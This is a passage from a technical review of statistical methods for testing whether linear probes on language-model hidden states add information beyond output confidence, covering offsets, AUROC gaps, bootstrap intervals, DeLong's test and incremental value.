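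Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. They reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margin reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added information as well as moving the threshold.

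The threshold should come from the same model, prompt and kind of item as the test. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) corrected twelve language models by subtracting each answer's average log-probability, estimated from about 100 questions with each answer correct equally often. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of yes/no reading questions from 59.0% to 87.9%. But a correction reused for another model or another prompt kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten.

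An offset doesn't always recover so much accuracy. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B logic problems with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. They scored each answer by the total log-probability of a fixed string containing it. "Unknown" scored highest in 999 of 1,000 problems, so accuracy was 33.3%. They then added a constant to the scores of two of the answers, chosen on other, unlabelled problems so that each answer won equally often. This raised accuracy to 60.2%, but a probe reached 83.0%.

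The remaining 23-point gap probably overstates the probe's advantage. Comparing only the logits for the three answer words, at the position the probe read, gave 57.4% accuracy without any correction. Adding fitted offsets to those logits would give a stronger baseline than the corrected string scores.

### Applying a 5-point trigger

A researcher can use an accuracy threshold to decide when to begin this diagnosis. Cacioli's 5-point threshold, which comes from the study of image classifiers, is only an illustration here.

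| Model and output | Probe's accuracy minus the output's | Above 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, emitted answer | 39.8 points | Yes |
| 0.6B, fitted threshold | 8.8 points | Yes |
| 4B, emitted answer | 1.8 points | No |

At 0.6B, the trigger still fires after the correction, but the cause is now a difference in ranking. The normal formula predicts a gap of 9.4 points from the two AUROCs alone, slightly more than the 8.8 that remain, so adjusting the threshold further would not help. The researcher should now test whether the AUROC gap of 0.076 is real.

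The trigger would also fire for the 8B model's free-form answers. By the same formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.989 should be right about 94.7% of the time, 10 points more than the free-form answers. The difference between the probe and the margin with a fitted threshold would be only about half a point.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance. The table adds a fourth explanation for margins that rank items backwards.

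| Diagnosis | Margin's label AUROC | Probe's label AUROC | Does a fitted threshold help? | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Yes | Use the corrected output as the baseline |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | No | Test whether the probe's lead is real |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No | Make no claim of hidden knowledge |
| Inverted | Well below 0.5 | Usually high | No | Check the code and the answer labels, then learn the direction from training data |

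An accuracy gap can have more than one of these causes. For Qwen3-0.6B, the gap comes mostly from miscalibration, but the probe also ranks conclusions somewhat better than the model's margin does. The paper gives no numerical limits for "high" or "near 0.5", so a researcher should set them before looking at the results.

The researchers needed a task on which the method could fail to find hidden knowledge, because a method that always found it would be useless. They described an ant moving around a grid (e.g. "move 3 units left") and asked whether it ended at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another route with the same number of steps, so the position alone didn't reveal whether the answer was true. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

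Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six steps, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. On routes of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The method can return a largely negative result, as it did on the longer routes, but this doesn't mean the model computed nothing. With 1,600 trials, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly 0.014, so 0.581 is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. A more flexible probe might also find information that a linear one misses. On the shorter routes, neither readout is accurate, but the probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than its lead on the logic task.

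The clearest example of concealed information comes from models that read images. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) marked a shape in one picture and asked which of four lettered shapes in a second picture was its exact copy. With irregular squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe at the answer position reached 64%. Zhang then fitted a classifier to the log-probabilities of the four letters, which can correct a preference for one letter and reweight the others. The probe still beat this classifier by 21.3 points (95% interval 17.9 to 24.6).

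A flexible probe doesn't always win such a comparison. On matching points in photographs, the same kind of probe beat the calibrated output by at most 2.6 points and sometimes lost to it. When Zhang removed or amplified the part of the hidden state that the probe used, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. The probe evidently used information that the model didn't use for its answer, at least at that layer.

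An accuracy gap can come from an inverted margin. Another version of the logic task replaced YES and NO with arbitrary symbols, where "B" was correct if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but with the letters reversed. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50% because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Reversing the sign of the margin would give an AUROC of 0.97.

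*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the gap. The study trained probes on two language models answering multiple-choice questions, then shuffled the letters attached to the options. Just after the last option, the hidden states carried information about which option the model had chosen, whatever its letter. Information about the letter appeared later, near the point where the model answers. A model that works in these two stages could choose the correct option and still give the wrong letter.

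Backward rankings also occur with ordinary words. Laubrock asked six language models, before and after assistant training, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. After that training, Qwen3-8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.24. Laubrock points out that a shifted threshold can't explain a value below chance, because the shift moves every score by the same amount.

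The probes' success at separating the same texts isn't strong evidence of a concealed judgement, because simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well. For several models, a probe trained on newspaper articles also ranked chat messages backwards. A model's answers could be below chance because it applies cues from one kind of text to another where they indicate the opposite.

### What internal access still adds

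Correcting the threshold doesn't remove the whole difference between the probe and the output. On the logic task, the probe's lead in label AUROC shrank with model size but stayed above zero:

| Model | Probe's lead over the margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.076 | 0.057 to 0.096 |
| 4B | 0.010 | 0.001 to 0.019 |
| 8B | 0.008 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and the probe got 52 of those (63.4%) right. The probe was wrong on about 60 questions in total. Thirty of them were among the model's 82 errors, so it must also have missed about 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. The net gain was therefore about 22 questions, or 1.8 points. Someone using the model couldn't gain all 52 because they wouldn't know in advance which answers to replace.

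The readout recovered 52 of the model's errors, whereas copying the model's answers would recover none and random guessing would recover about 41. The hidden states therefore seem to carry some evidence that is missing from the model's answers, although a fitted threshold or a better output score might also recover part of it.

These sizes may not carry over to other settings. The logic and maze tasks are synthetic and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions, but the visible text explained the probes' success. The threshold problem also occurs outside synthetic tasks, though. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions with the plain prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

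### Gaps as misaligned directions

A different explanation for accuracy gaps is that models represent the correct answer along directions that their output doesn't depend on. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden states: a "knowledge probe" that predicted the correct option, and a "prediction probe" that predicted the option the model would choose. The weights of each probe define a subspace, a small set of directions in the space of hidden states.

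For Llama-3.1-8B, the knowledge probe beat the model's answers by 19.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 29.3 points on BBQ-Age, a test of age stereotypes. On several tests of school and professional knowledge, the gap was close to zero. The two subspaces were nearly perpendicular in late layers. Across eight benchmarks, the angle between them was larger where the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more often. The rank correlation between angle and disagreement was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for a Qwen model, but the Qwen result was not statistically significant.

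Park and colleagues then changed the hidden states while the model ran. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change that sets the prediction probe's scores to a chosen multiple of the knowledge probe's scores. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Feeding information from the knowledge probe back into the model can therefore improve its answers. But the comparison lacks a baseline with fitted output offsets, so it doesn't show that recovering the accuracy required hidden states.

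The correlation between angle and disagreement is also hard to interpret. When a model is nearly always right, the correct option and the chosen option are nearly always the same, so the two probes are trained on almost identical labels and should end up with similar weights. When the model makes many mistakes, the labels differ more often, so the weights should differ more. A large angle could therefore be a result of the errors rather than their cause.

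A readout direction can separate two classes well even when it is at a large angle to the difference between their average hidden states. In the 4B model on the logic task, the angle between the readout direction $u$ and the difference between the average states for valid and invalid conclusions was about 75 degrees, but $u$ separated the two classes as well as the best probe direction did. Hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so a good readout has to avoid the noisy directions as well as follow the difference between classes.

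The same caution applies to *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), which studies counting. When Qwen3-8B had to choose among nine digits, it gave the right count 13.7% of the time, while a probe reached 98.7%. The directions that encoded the count were almost perpendicular to the digits' rows in the unembedding matrix. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular too, so the angle alone is weak evidence about the cause of the gap. Better evidence comes from retraining only those nine rows, which raised accuracy to 60.7%. The final hidden state therefore contained much information about the count that the original rows did not capture. A baseline with one fitted offset per digit would show how much of that gain came from new directions and how much from moved thresholds.

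For Park and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, fitting an offset for each letter probably wouldn't recover much accuracy, because they chose prompts for which the model used the option symbols about equally often and varied the order of each question's options. But a model can be biased against an answer because of its meaning. On about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't provide enough information. Llama chose that option as little as 13% of the time, which alone would make at least 37% of its answers wrong. Its error rate on BBQ-Age was 40%. Adding a constant, fitted on training questions, to the logit of whichever option says "undetermined" would test how much of the 29-point gap is a threshold problem.

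## Testing whether a discrimination gap is real

Type-2 AUROC measures how well a readout's confidence separates its own correct answers from its own mistakes, so the scores of two readouts may not be comparable even when both answer the same questions. A less accurate readout can score higher just because its extra mistakes are easy to spot.

### How extra mistakes can raise the score

Suppose softmax gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and has a Type-2 AUROC of 0.80. A probe gets the same 10 wrong plus 10 more, and its confidence on the extra ones is close to zero. Assume that the 10 shared errors still average 0.80 against the 80 answers that remain correct. The 10 obvious errors rank below every correct answer, so they average 1.00. Each group of errors forms 800 pairs with the correct answers, which gives the probe a Type-2 AUROC of

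$$\frac{0.80 + 1.00}{2} = 0.90$$

The probe is 10 points less accurate and no better at detecting the original errors, yet it has a discrimination gap of +0.10. The assumption about the shared errors matters because 10 answers are no longer in the correct group. If those were the least confident correct answers, the remaining 80 would be easier to separate from the errors, and the probe would score higher.

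Other measures give a different picture of the same two readouts:

| Measure | Softmax | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AUROC for spotting softmax's errors | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Type-2 AUROC on the 90 questions where they agree | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| Type-2 AUROC divided by the value expected at that accuracy | 0.93 | 1.18 |

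### Using one set of labels

The simplest remedy is to choose one set of answers, usually the network's own, and measure how strongly each readout supports them. With two possible answers, the probe's support for softmax's answer is just below zero on the 10 questions where the probe and softmax disagree. The probe ranks these 10 correct answers below all 10 errors. This leaves 640 of the 900 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.71, so the gap changes from +0.10 to −0.09.

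In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. The output score was the probability of YES relative to NO, and the probe read attention-head activations from the same judging prompt. Both scores ranked the same solutions against the same labels, so unequal errors can't explain the discrimination gaps, which ranged from −0.015 to 0.169. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, and Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a trained output baseline would be fairer.

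Reducing the output score to YES or NO would have created a large false gap. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the output score had an AUROC of 0.873 with the full probability and 0.582 with the verdict alone. The second figure is lower because a score with only two values leaves many pairs tied. The probe's AUROC was 0.858, so it would have appeared to be 0.276 ahead of the output score when it was 0.015 behind.

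Shared labels don't suit every claim. To find out whether a readout can recognise its own mistakes, a researcher has to test it on those mistakes. The researcher should then report accuracy with every Type-2 AUROC, and can use a measure that combines the two to show whether one readout is more useful overall.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers kept (the risk) against the share of answers kept (the coverage). In the example, discarding the probe's 10 least confident answers leaves 90, of which 10 are wrong. The risk is then 11.1%, which is higher than the 10% risk from keeping all 100 softmax answers. If the two readouts have the same confidence wherever they agree, the probe's risk is never lower than softmax's at the same coverage.

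Traub and colleagues derived a formula for the area under their generalised version of the curve. With accuracy $a$ and Type-2 AUROC $A$, it is

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the area added by imperfect ranking. The second is the area that would remain if confidence ranked every correct answer above every error.

The formula also helps interpret the deficit of 0.082 that Cacioli found for the energy probe on standard image classifiers. It gives about 0.050 for softmax and 0.099 for the probe when applied to the ten-seed averages. If the probe had matched softmax's accuracy but kept its own AUROC, it would have scored 0.064, so most of the difference comes from accuracy rather than ranking.

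The curve's sensitivity to accuracy is a drawback when only the quality of the confidence scores matters, so Bernhardt and colleagues preferred AUROC. The curve also treats all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical curves even when one system's errors are more serious.

Software for these curves needs checking, because Jaeger and colleagues found two faults in earlier code. One program ordered tied answers arbitrarily, which added noise. Another let the risk drop to zero below the smallest coverage a method could reach, which favoured methods that gave many answers the same top confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles ties by averaging the risk over all possible orders within each tied group.

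The curves can show that a model is less accurate when it is more confident. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, asked 20 language models whether they wanted to keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all items but on only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. The confidence scale had only four levels, so the exact figure may depend on how the analysis ordered ties. Ties can't explain the inversion itself, because only 25.3% of the answers the model chose to keep were correct.

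A single AUROC can also hide a difference at the coverage a user needs. Gulati and Wunder prove that, if a share $\pi$ of the answers are wrong and a reviewer checks the least confident ones first, then

$$\text{average share of errors found} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)A$$

where the average covers every review budget from none of the answers to all of them, and $A$ is the AUROC. Someone who can check only 5% of answers cares about one point in that average. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where the probe's AUROC was slightly lower than the output score's, checking the least confident 5% found 40.2% of errors with the probe and 30.8% with the output score. A discrimination gap near zero therefore doesn't rule out a useful advantage at a particular budget, but the researcher should choose that budget before seeing the results.

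### Meta-d′ and its limits

Psychologists have a measure intended to correct Type-2 AUROC for task performance. Fleming and Lau illustrate the need for it with the example of a person who performs at chance on a two-choice task. Half of the answers are right by luck, and the person's confidence could not separate them from the wrong ones.

The correction starts from $d'$, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory. If the evidence is normally distributed, each value of $d'$ implies a particular type-2 curve for someone with ideal confidence. Meta-$d'$ is the value of $d'$ whose ideal curve matches the observed one. Dividing meta-$d'$ by the actual $d'$ gives what *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* calls metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means confidence is as good as the person's accuracy allows.

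With equal spreads and an unbiased threshold, an ideal readout has a Type-2 AUROC of 0.86 at 90% accuracy and 0.76 at 80%. Lower accuracy therefore reduces the score in this model, whereas it raised the score in the example. The direction of the bias depends on whether the extra errors are doubtful cases or obvious ones.

One of the 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* is a simpler correction that divides the observed Type-2 AUROC by the expected one. In the example, this gives 0.93 for softmax and 1.18 for the probe, which makes the probe's misleading win look larger. The 10 errors with almost no confidence don't fit a normal distribution, and the probe scores above the model's ideal, so a ratio well above 1 is a reason to look at the errors.

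A second problem, specific to readouts, is that the same margin usually supplies both the answer and the confidence on a yes/no task. If the margins are normal with equal spread, meta-$d'$ equals $d'$ and their ratio is 1 for strong and weak readouts alike, so the ratio can't show which readout has more information about the answer. The standard model also assumes two choices, so it doesn't directly fit a ten-class classifier or freely written answers.

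### The paired bootstrap

Even when both scores are tested against the same labels, a gap between them may reflect the particular items in the test. The physics study *Confidence Without Cause* addressed this by comparing a probe with a trained output score on the same items and reporting the uncertainty of the difference.

The researchers wrote families of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, the problem was to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the irrelevant detail was the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules all four times, but it gave that answer only about a third as much probability with the largest floor area as with the smallest. The label was whether such details reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. The probe predicted this label from hidden states,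 while the baseline classifier, trained on the same labels, predicted it from the entropy of the next token.

The probe's AUROC on 135 families was 0.760 and entropy's was 0.727, a difference of 0.033. To measure the uncertainty in this difference, the researchers drew 135 families at random with replacement 10,000 times, and each time subtracted entropy's AUROC from the probe's. The middle 95% of the differences ran from −0.074 to 0.141, and the probe was ahead in 72% of the draws.

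Using the same draw for both scores matters because an unusually easy set of items raises both, and much of that effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Here little of it cancelled. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.042, so the difference would have a standard error of 0.060 if the scores were unrelated, and the interval implies only slightly less, 0.055. The two scores evidently rank families quite differently, so it is worth testing whether a model that uses both does better than entropy alone.

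The researchers describe the probe as performing on par with entropy, but the interval is too wide to show that. It runs from 0.07 worse than entropy to 0.14 better. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, so the study would need about 1,400 similar families for the interval around a gap of 0.033 to exclude zero, and about 2,900 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

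The observed gap may also be larger than the true gap. Layer 18 gave the best AUROC of the model's 28 layers on the same families, and the interval doesn't adjust for that choice.

### When items belong together

An ordinary bootstrap treats items as independent. If every item in a test appeared four times, the confidence interval would become half as wide, although the test would contain no new information. A cluster bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole groups, such as all versions of a problem or all steps of a reasoning chain.

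The physics researchers resampled whole families of prompts for the comparison with entropy, but they probably resampled individual prompts for the probe that read one version at a time. That probe's 95% interval is 0.084 wide, about half the 0.167 for the probe that averaged over each family. Resampling 540 separate prompts instead of 135 families would narrow the interval by about that much.

Families can resemble each other too. An audit of the benchmark found 34 clusters of similar templates, which covered 110 of its 155 families. Correlation within groups multiplies the variance of an average by roughly $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation. With about three families per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, intervals would be about a quarter wider. A bootstrap over clusters would account for this, but not for training items that closely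 resemble test items.

### DeLong's test

DeLong's test, which dates from 1988, estimates the uncertainty of an AUROC difference without resampling. For every positive item, it calculates the share of negative items that rank below it, and for every negative item, the share of positive items that rank above it. It does this for both scores and subtracts. If $d_i$ are the differences for the $m$ positive items and $e_j$ those for the $n$ negative items, the standard error satisfies

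$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{var}(d_i)}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(e_j)}{n}$$

The researcher divides the gap by this standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. For two fixed scores on independent held-out items, the test should agree closely with a paired bootstrap. The basic test doesn't account for clustering among items.

A test that divides the gap by its standard error can mislead when one model contains the other. Suppose one logistic regression uses entropy and a second adds a probe's score. If the score adds nothing, its true weight is zero, and with enough data the two models rank items almost identically. The gap and its standard error then shrink towards zero together, and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. When researchers fit and test both models on the same items, this usually makes the test too conservative, so it can miss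 a real improvement.

Using held-out items makes the test much safer, but it then tests whether one fitted model ranks items better than another, rather than whether the extra weight is zero. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares nested models with cross-validated AUROCs and a paired bootstrap.

### Variation between training runs

Both methods normally keep the trained probe fixed, so their intervals reflect how the gap might vary across test items but not across training runs. That is enough for a claim about one finished probe, but a claim that hidden states support better predictions in general must also account for variation across training runs.

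Gulati and Wunder report the variation from training separately from their intervals. The AUROCs of probes that differed only in their random starting weights had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014, depending on the model and data set. For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, the probe's lead was 0.030, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.063. Retraining the probes could easily move the lower limit below zero, even though they averaged five probes to reduce this variation.

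More test items can't replace more training runs. With 100,000 items and one run, the interval may be very narrow around a gap that would not appear in the next run. The researcher should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with several seeds and report the gap for each one.

### The smallest difference that matters

An interval above zero shows that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap may still be too small to matter. With enough items, the interval will exclude zero for almost any difference. A well-trained probe on the final hidden state can be expected to beat the margin slightly.

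The researcher should therefore set the smallest difference of interest in advance, as with validity thresholds. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a study of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They counted a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05 in AUROC and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

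One probe used the hidden states from a written solution to a hard mathematics problem to predict whether the final answer was right. The baseline used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The data covered about 36,000 problems, most with four solutions, and the bootstrap resampled whole problems. The probe beat the baseline by 0.035 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.039) on the smaller model and by 0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) on the larger one.

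Both intervals lie between zero and 0.05, so the probe has a real advantage, but a smaller one than Subhnil and colleagues were looking for. Variation between training runs has little effect on this result. The larger model's probe had a standard deviation of 0.008 across five seeds, and including this variation would raise the upper limit from 0.040 to roughly 0.045.

The result depends on the strength of the baseline. The baseline classifier had AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.773 on the two models, while a less flexible logistic regression on the same eleven features had 0.755 and 0.738. The probe would have beaten the logistic regression by 0.059 and 0.071, passing the 0.05 threshold on both models. The comparison also provides little evidence about softmax, because the baseline used the text of the solutions rather than the output probabilities.

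Applying the same 0.05 threshold to other comparisons shows the possible outcomes. These verdicts are illustrations, because only Subhnil and colleagues chose that threshold for their own experiment.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict with a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 on harder mathematics (Gulati and Wunder) | 0.169 | 0.154 to 0.184 | Large enough to matter |
| Solution correctness, 4B (Subhnil and colleagues) | 0.035 | 0.032 to 0.039 | Real, but too small |
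| Qwen2.5 on GSM8K (Gulati and Wunder) | −0.015 | −0.048 to 0.017 | Too small in either direction |
| Physics details (*Confidence Without Cause*) | 0.033 | −0.074 to 0.141 | Undetermined |

These verdicts require the whole interval to be on one side of the threshold. Subhnil and colleagues used a weaker rule, comparing only the gap itself with 0.05. The choice of rule matters for another of their classifiers, which separated problems the model could never solve from problems where one step had ruined a promising attempt. It led the best baseline by 0.055 on the larger model and 0.049 on the smaller one, so it passed on the first and failed on the second. But both intervals included 0.05, so it is unclear on either model whether the advantage is large enough. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* takes the stricter approach for another kind of AUROC difference,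 testing whether it exceeds 0.05 rather than zero.

The threshold of 0.05 is only a round number, but Gulati and Wunder's formula can be used to choose one with a practical meaning. About 20% of the 4B model's solutions were wrong, so a gap of 0.035 means that, averaged over all review budgets, the probe would find 2.8 more of every 100 errors than the text baseline. For a gap of 0.05, the figure is 4. Someone deciding whether to set up access to hidden states can judge how many additional errors the probe would have to find to justify the work, and set the threshold accordingly.

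## Measuring what a readout adds to output confidence

A readout's incremental value is how much its score improves the predictions of a model that already uses the output scores. A discrimination gap compares the readout and an output score separately, but anyone who can read the activations can use both. A readout that ranks answers less well than softmax can still improve a prediction that combines the two, and a readout that beats a weak output score can add nothing to a stronger set of scores.

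Suppose a network answers 400 questions, and we sort its answers by whether softmax confidence and a probe's score are high or low:

| Confidence | Probe score | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 | 90 |
| High | Low | 100 | 75 |
| Low | High | 100 | 50 |
| Low | Low | 100 | 25 |

Output confidence separates the network's correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.604 for the probe. But at both confidence levels, answers with a high probe score are more often correct, so using both scores raises the AUROC by 0.052, to 0.786.

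Suppose that a second output score, P(True), splits the 400 answers exactly as the probe does. Confidence and P(True) together then reach 0.786, and the probe adds nothing to them. A study that compared the probe only with an output score that reaches 0.55 would still report a lead of 0.054 for the probe.

With graded scores, the result depends on how far the two scores overlap. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the sensitivities ($d'$) of the output score and the readout, and let $r$ be their correlation among answers of the same correctness. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spreads and correlation for right and wrong answers, the best weighted sum of the two has a sensitivity of

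$$d' = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1-r^2}}$$

If output confidence has a sensitivity of $d_1 = 1.5$ and the readout has $d_2 = 1.0$, their AUROCs are 0.856 and 0.760. Combining them raises the AUROC to 0.899 if the scores are uncorrelated within each group. If their within-group correlation $r$ equals $d_2/d_1$, or 0.67, the combined AUROC stays at 0.856 and the readout is redundant. The separate AUROCs are the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether the readout adds anything.

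### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in the study of grammar. Researchers usually took the performance of a probe on a representation $\phi$ and subtracted that of a probe on a simple baseline $B$, such as the identity of a word. Suppose $\phi$ encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so the probe on $\phi$ would perform worse than the probe on word identity. The difference would be negative even though $\phi$ holds exactly the information that word identity lacks.

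Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes and fills the empty place in one of them with zeros:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

In ELMo, subtraction measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, another language model, the apparent fading of part-of-speech information in the later layers was limited to what was already available from the word embeddings. The rest lasted much deeper into the network.

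Hewitt and colleagues interpret the difference as usable information. Ordinary information theory ignores the work of extraction, so an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable original. Their measure counts only what a chosen family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, \phi)$$

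Here $Y$ is the label, and each $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in the family can achieve with the inputs shown. If $B$ is a set of output scores and $\phi$ is a readout's score, this quantity is the readout's incremental value in log loss. The value can change with the classifier family, so a result for logistic regression may not hold for a more flexible classifier.

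Studies still commonly subtract the baseline's score from the readout's. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe predicted correctness 2.4 points more accurately than the best baseline built from the prompt, a difference within the noise. That comparison doesn't show whether combining the two would predict correctness better than either alone.

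### Comparing models with and without the readout

The first method for measuring incremental value has four steps:

1. Train the readout on some of the training items and score the others, rotating until every training item has a score from a readout that did not train on it. Scores on a readout's own training items are too good, and the next model would rely on them too heavily.
2. Fit a classifier to the output scores $s$ alone.
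3. Fit the same kind of classifier to the same items with the readout's score $r$ added.
4. Score held-out items with both classifiers and subtract.

With logistic regression, the two models are

$$\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = a_0 + b_0 \cdot s, \qquad \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = a_1 + b_1 \cdot s + c\,r$$

and the incremental value is the fall in log loss or the rise in AUROC from $p_0$ to $p_1$.

In the example of 400 answers, the first model gives every high-confidence answer a probability of 0.825 and every low-confidence answer 0.375. The second gives the four groups probabilities of 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If held-out answers follow the same proportions, log loss falls from 0.563 with the first model to 0.536 with the second, a gain of 0.027 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The AUROC gain is again 0.052.

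The second model must be able to use the output scores, which is easy to get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions to predict whether its answer would be correct. Earlier versions of the analysis compressed 24,576 hidden-state components together with a few output features, and in one data set the output features kept only 0.011% of the weight. The combined model then scored the same as the hidden states alone, so the apparent gain of 0.153 on a set of 1,164 questions was just the discrimination gap, 0.683 minus 0.530.

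Kirin fixed this by compressing the hidden states first and adding the other features afterwards. With this fix and six facts about each question in the baseline, the gain was 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Because both changes were made at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall. The result also depended on how ties were broken when dividing the questions into folds. Across 31 random tie orders, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

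A combined baseline can also be weaker than one of the scores available to it. In *Confidence Without Cause*, adding hidden states to a combined baseline that used no activations raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 (−0.001 to 0.137). The fitted entropy score alone reached 0.727, and the gain over that score is 0.045. The full model is therefore worth comparing with the best single output score as well as with the combination.

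### Hidden states against five blocks of output information

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran one of the most thorough tests of this kind, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model had to give the catalogue identifier for an attack technique or software weakness based on its description. A response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The second task was a multiple-choice test. Each model gave more than 8,600 responses to the first task and about 1,750 to the second.

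The baseline had five blocks: the answer's identity, its surface form (such as length), its text, the generation signals, and the prompt. For multiple choice, the generation signals were margins and entropy over the four answer letters, entropy over the whole vocabulary, the answer token's log-probability, and agreement among repeated samples. A logistic regression turned each block into one score, and a second regression combined the five. The full model added a sixth score from a linear probe on the layer 70% of the way through the network.

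| Model and task | Baseline AUROC | Probe alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

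On identifiers, the probe looks excellent on its own but performs worse than the baseline, and adding it to the baseline still helps a little. The baseline leaves almost no room for a larger gain, since even a perfect detector would have improved on Qwen's baseline AUROC by only 0.0111. Qwen's gains on the two tasks are similar as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect AUROC, at 14% and 16%.

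The identifier baseline is strong mainly because an invented identifier is wrong every time it appears. Knowing which identifier the model gave was enough for an AUROC of 0.9826. In a variant that used separate blocks of identifiers for training and testing and also changed the labels, Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029.

A better readout doesn't necessarily add much more beyond output confidence. When Li and colleagues rewrote each identifier as a statement about its existence and probed the statement instead, the probe's AUROC rose by 0.034, but its gain over the baseline rose by only 0.003.

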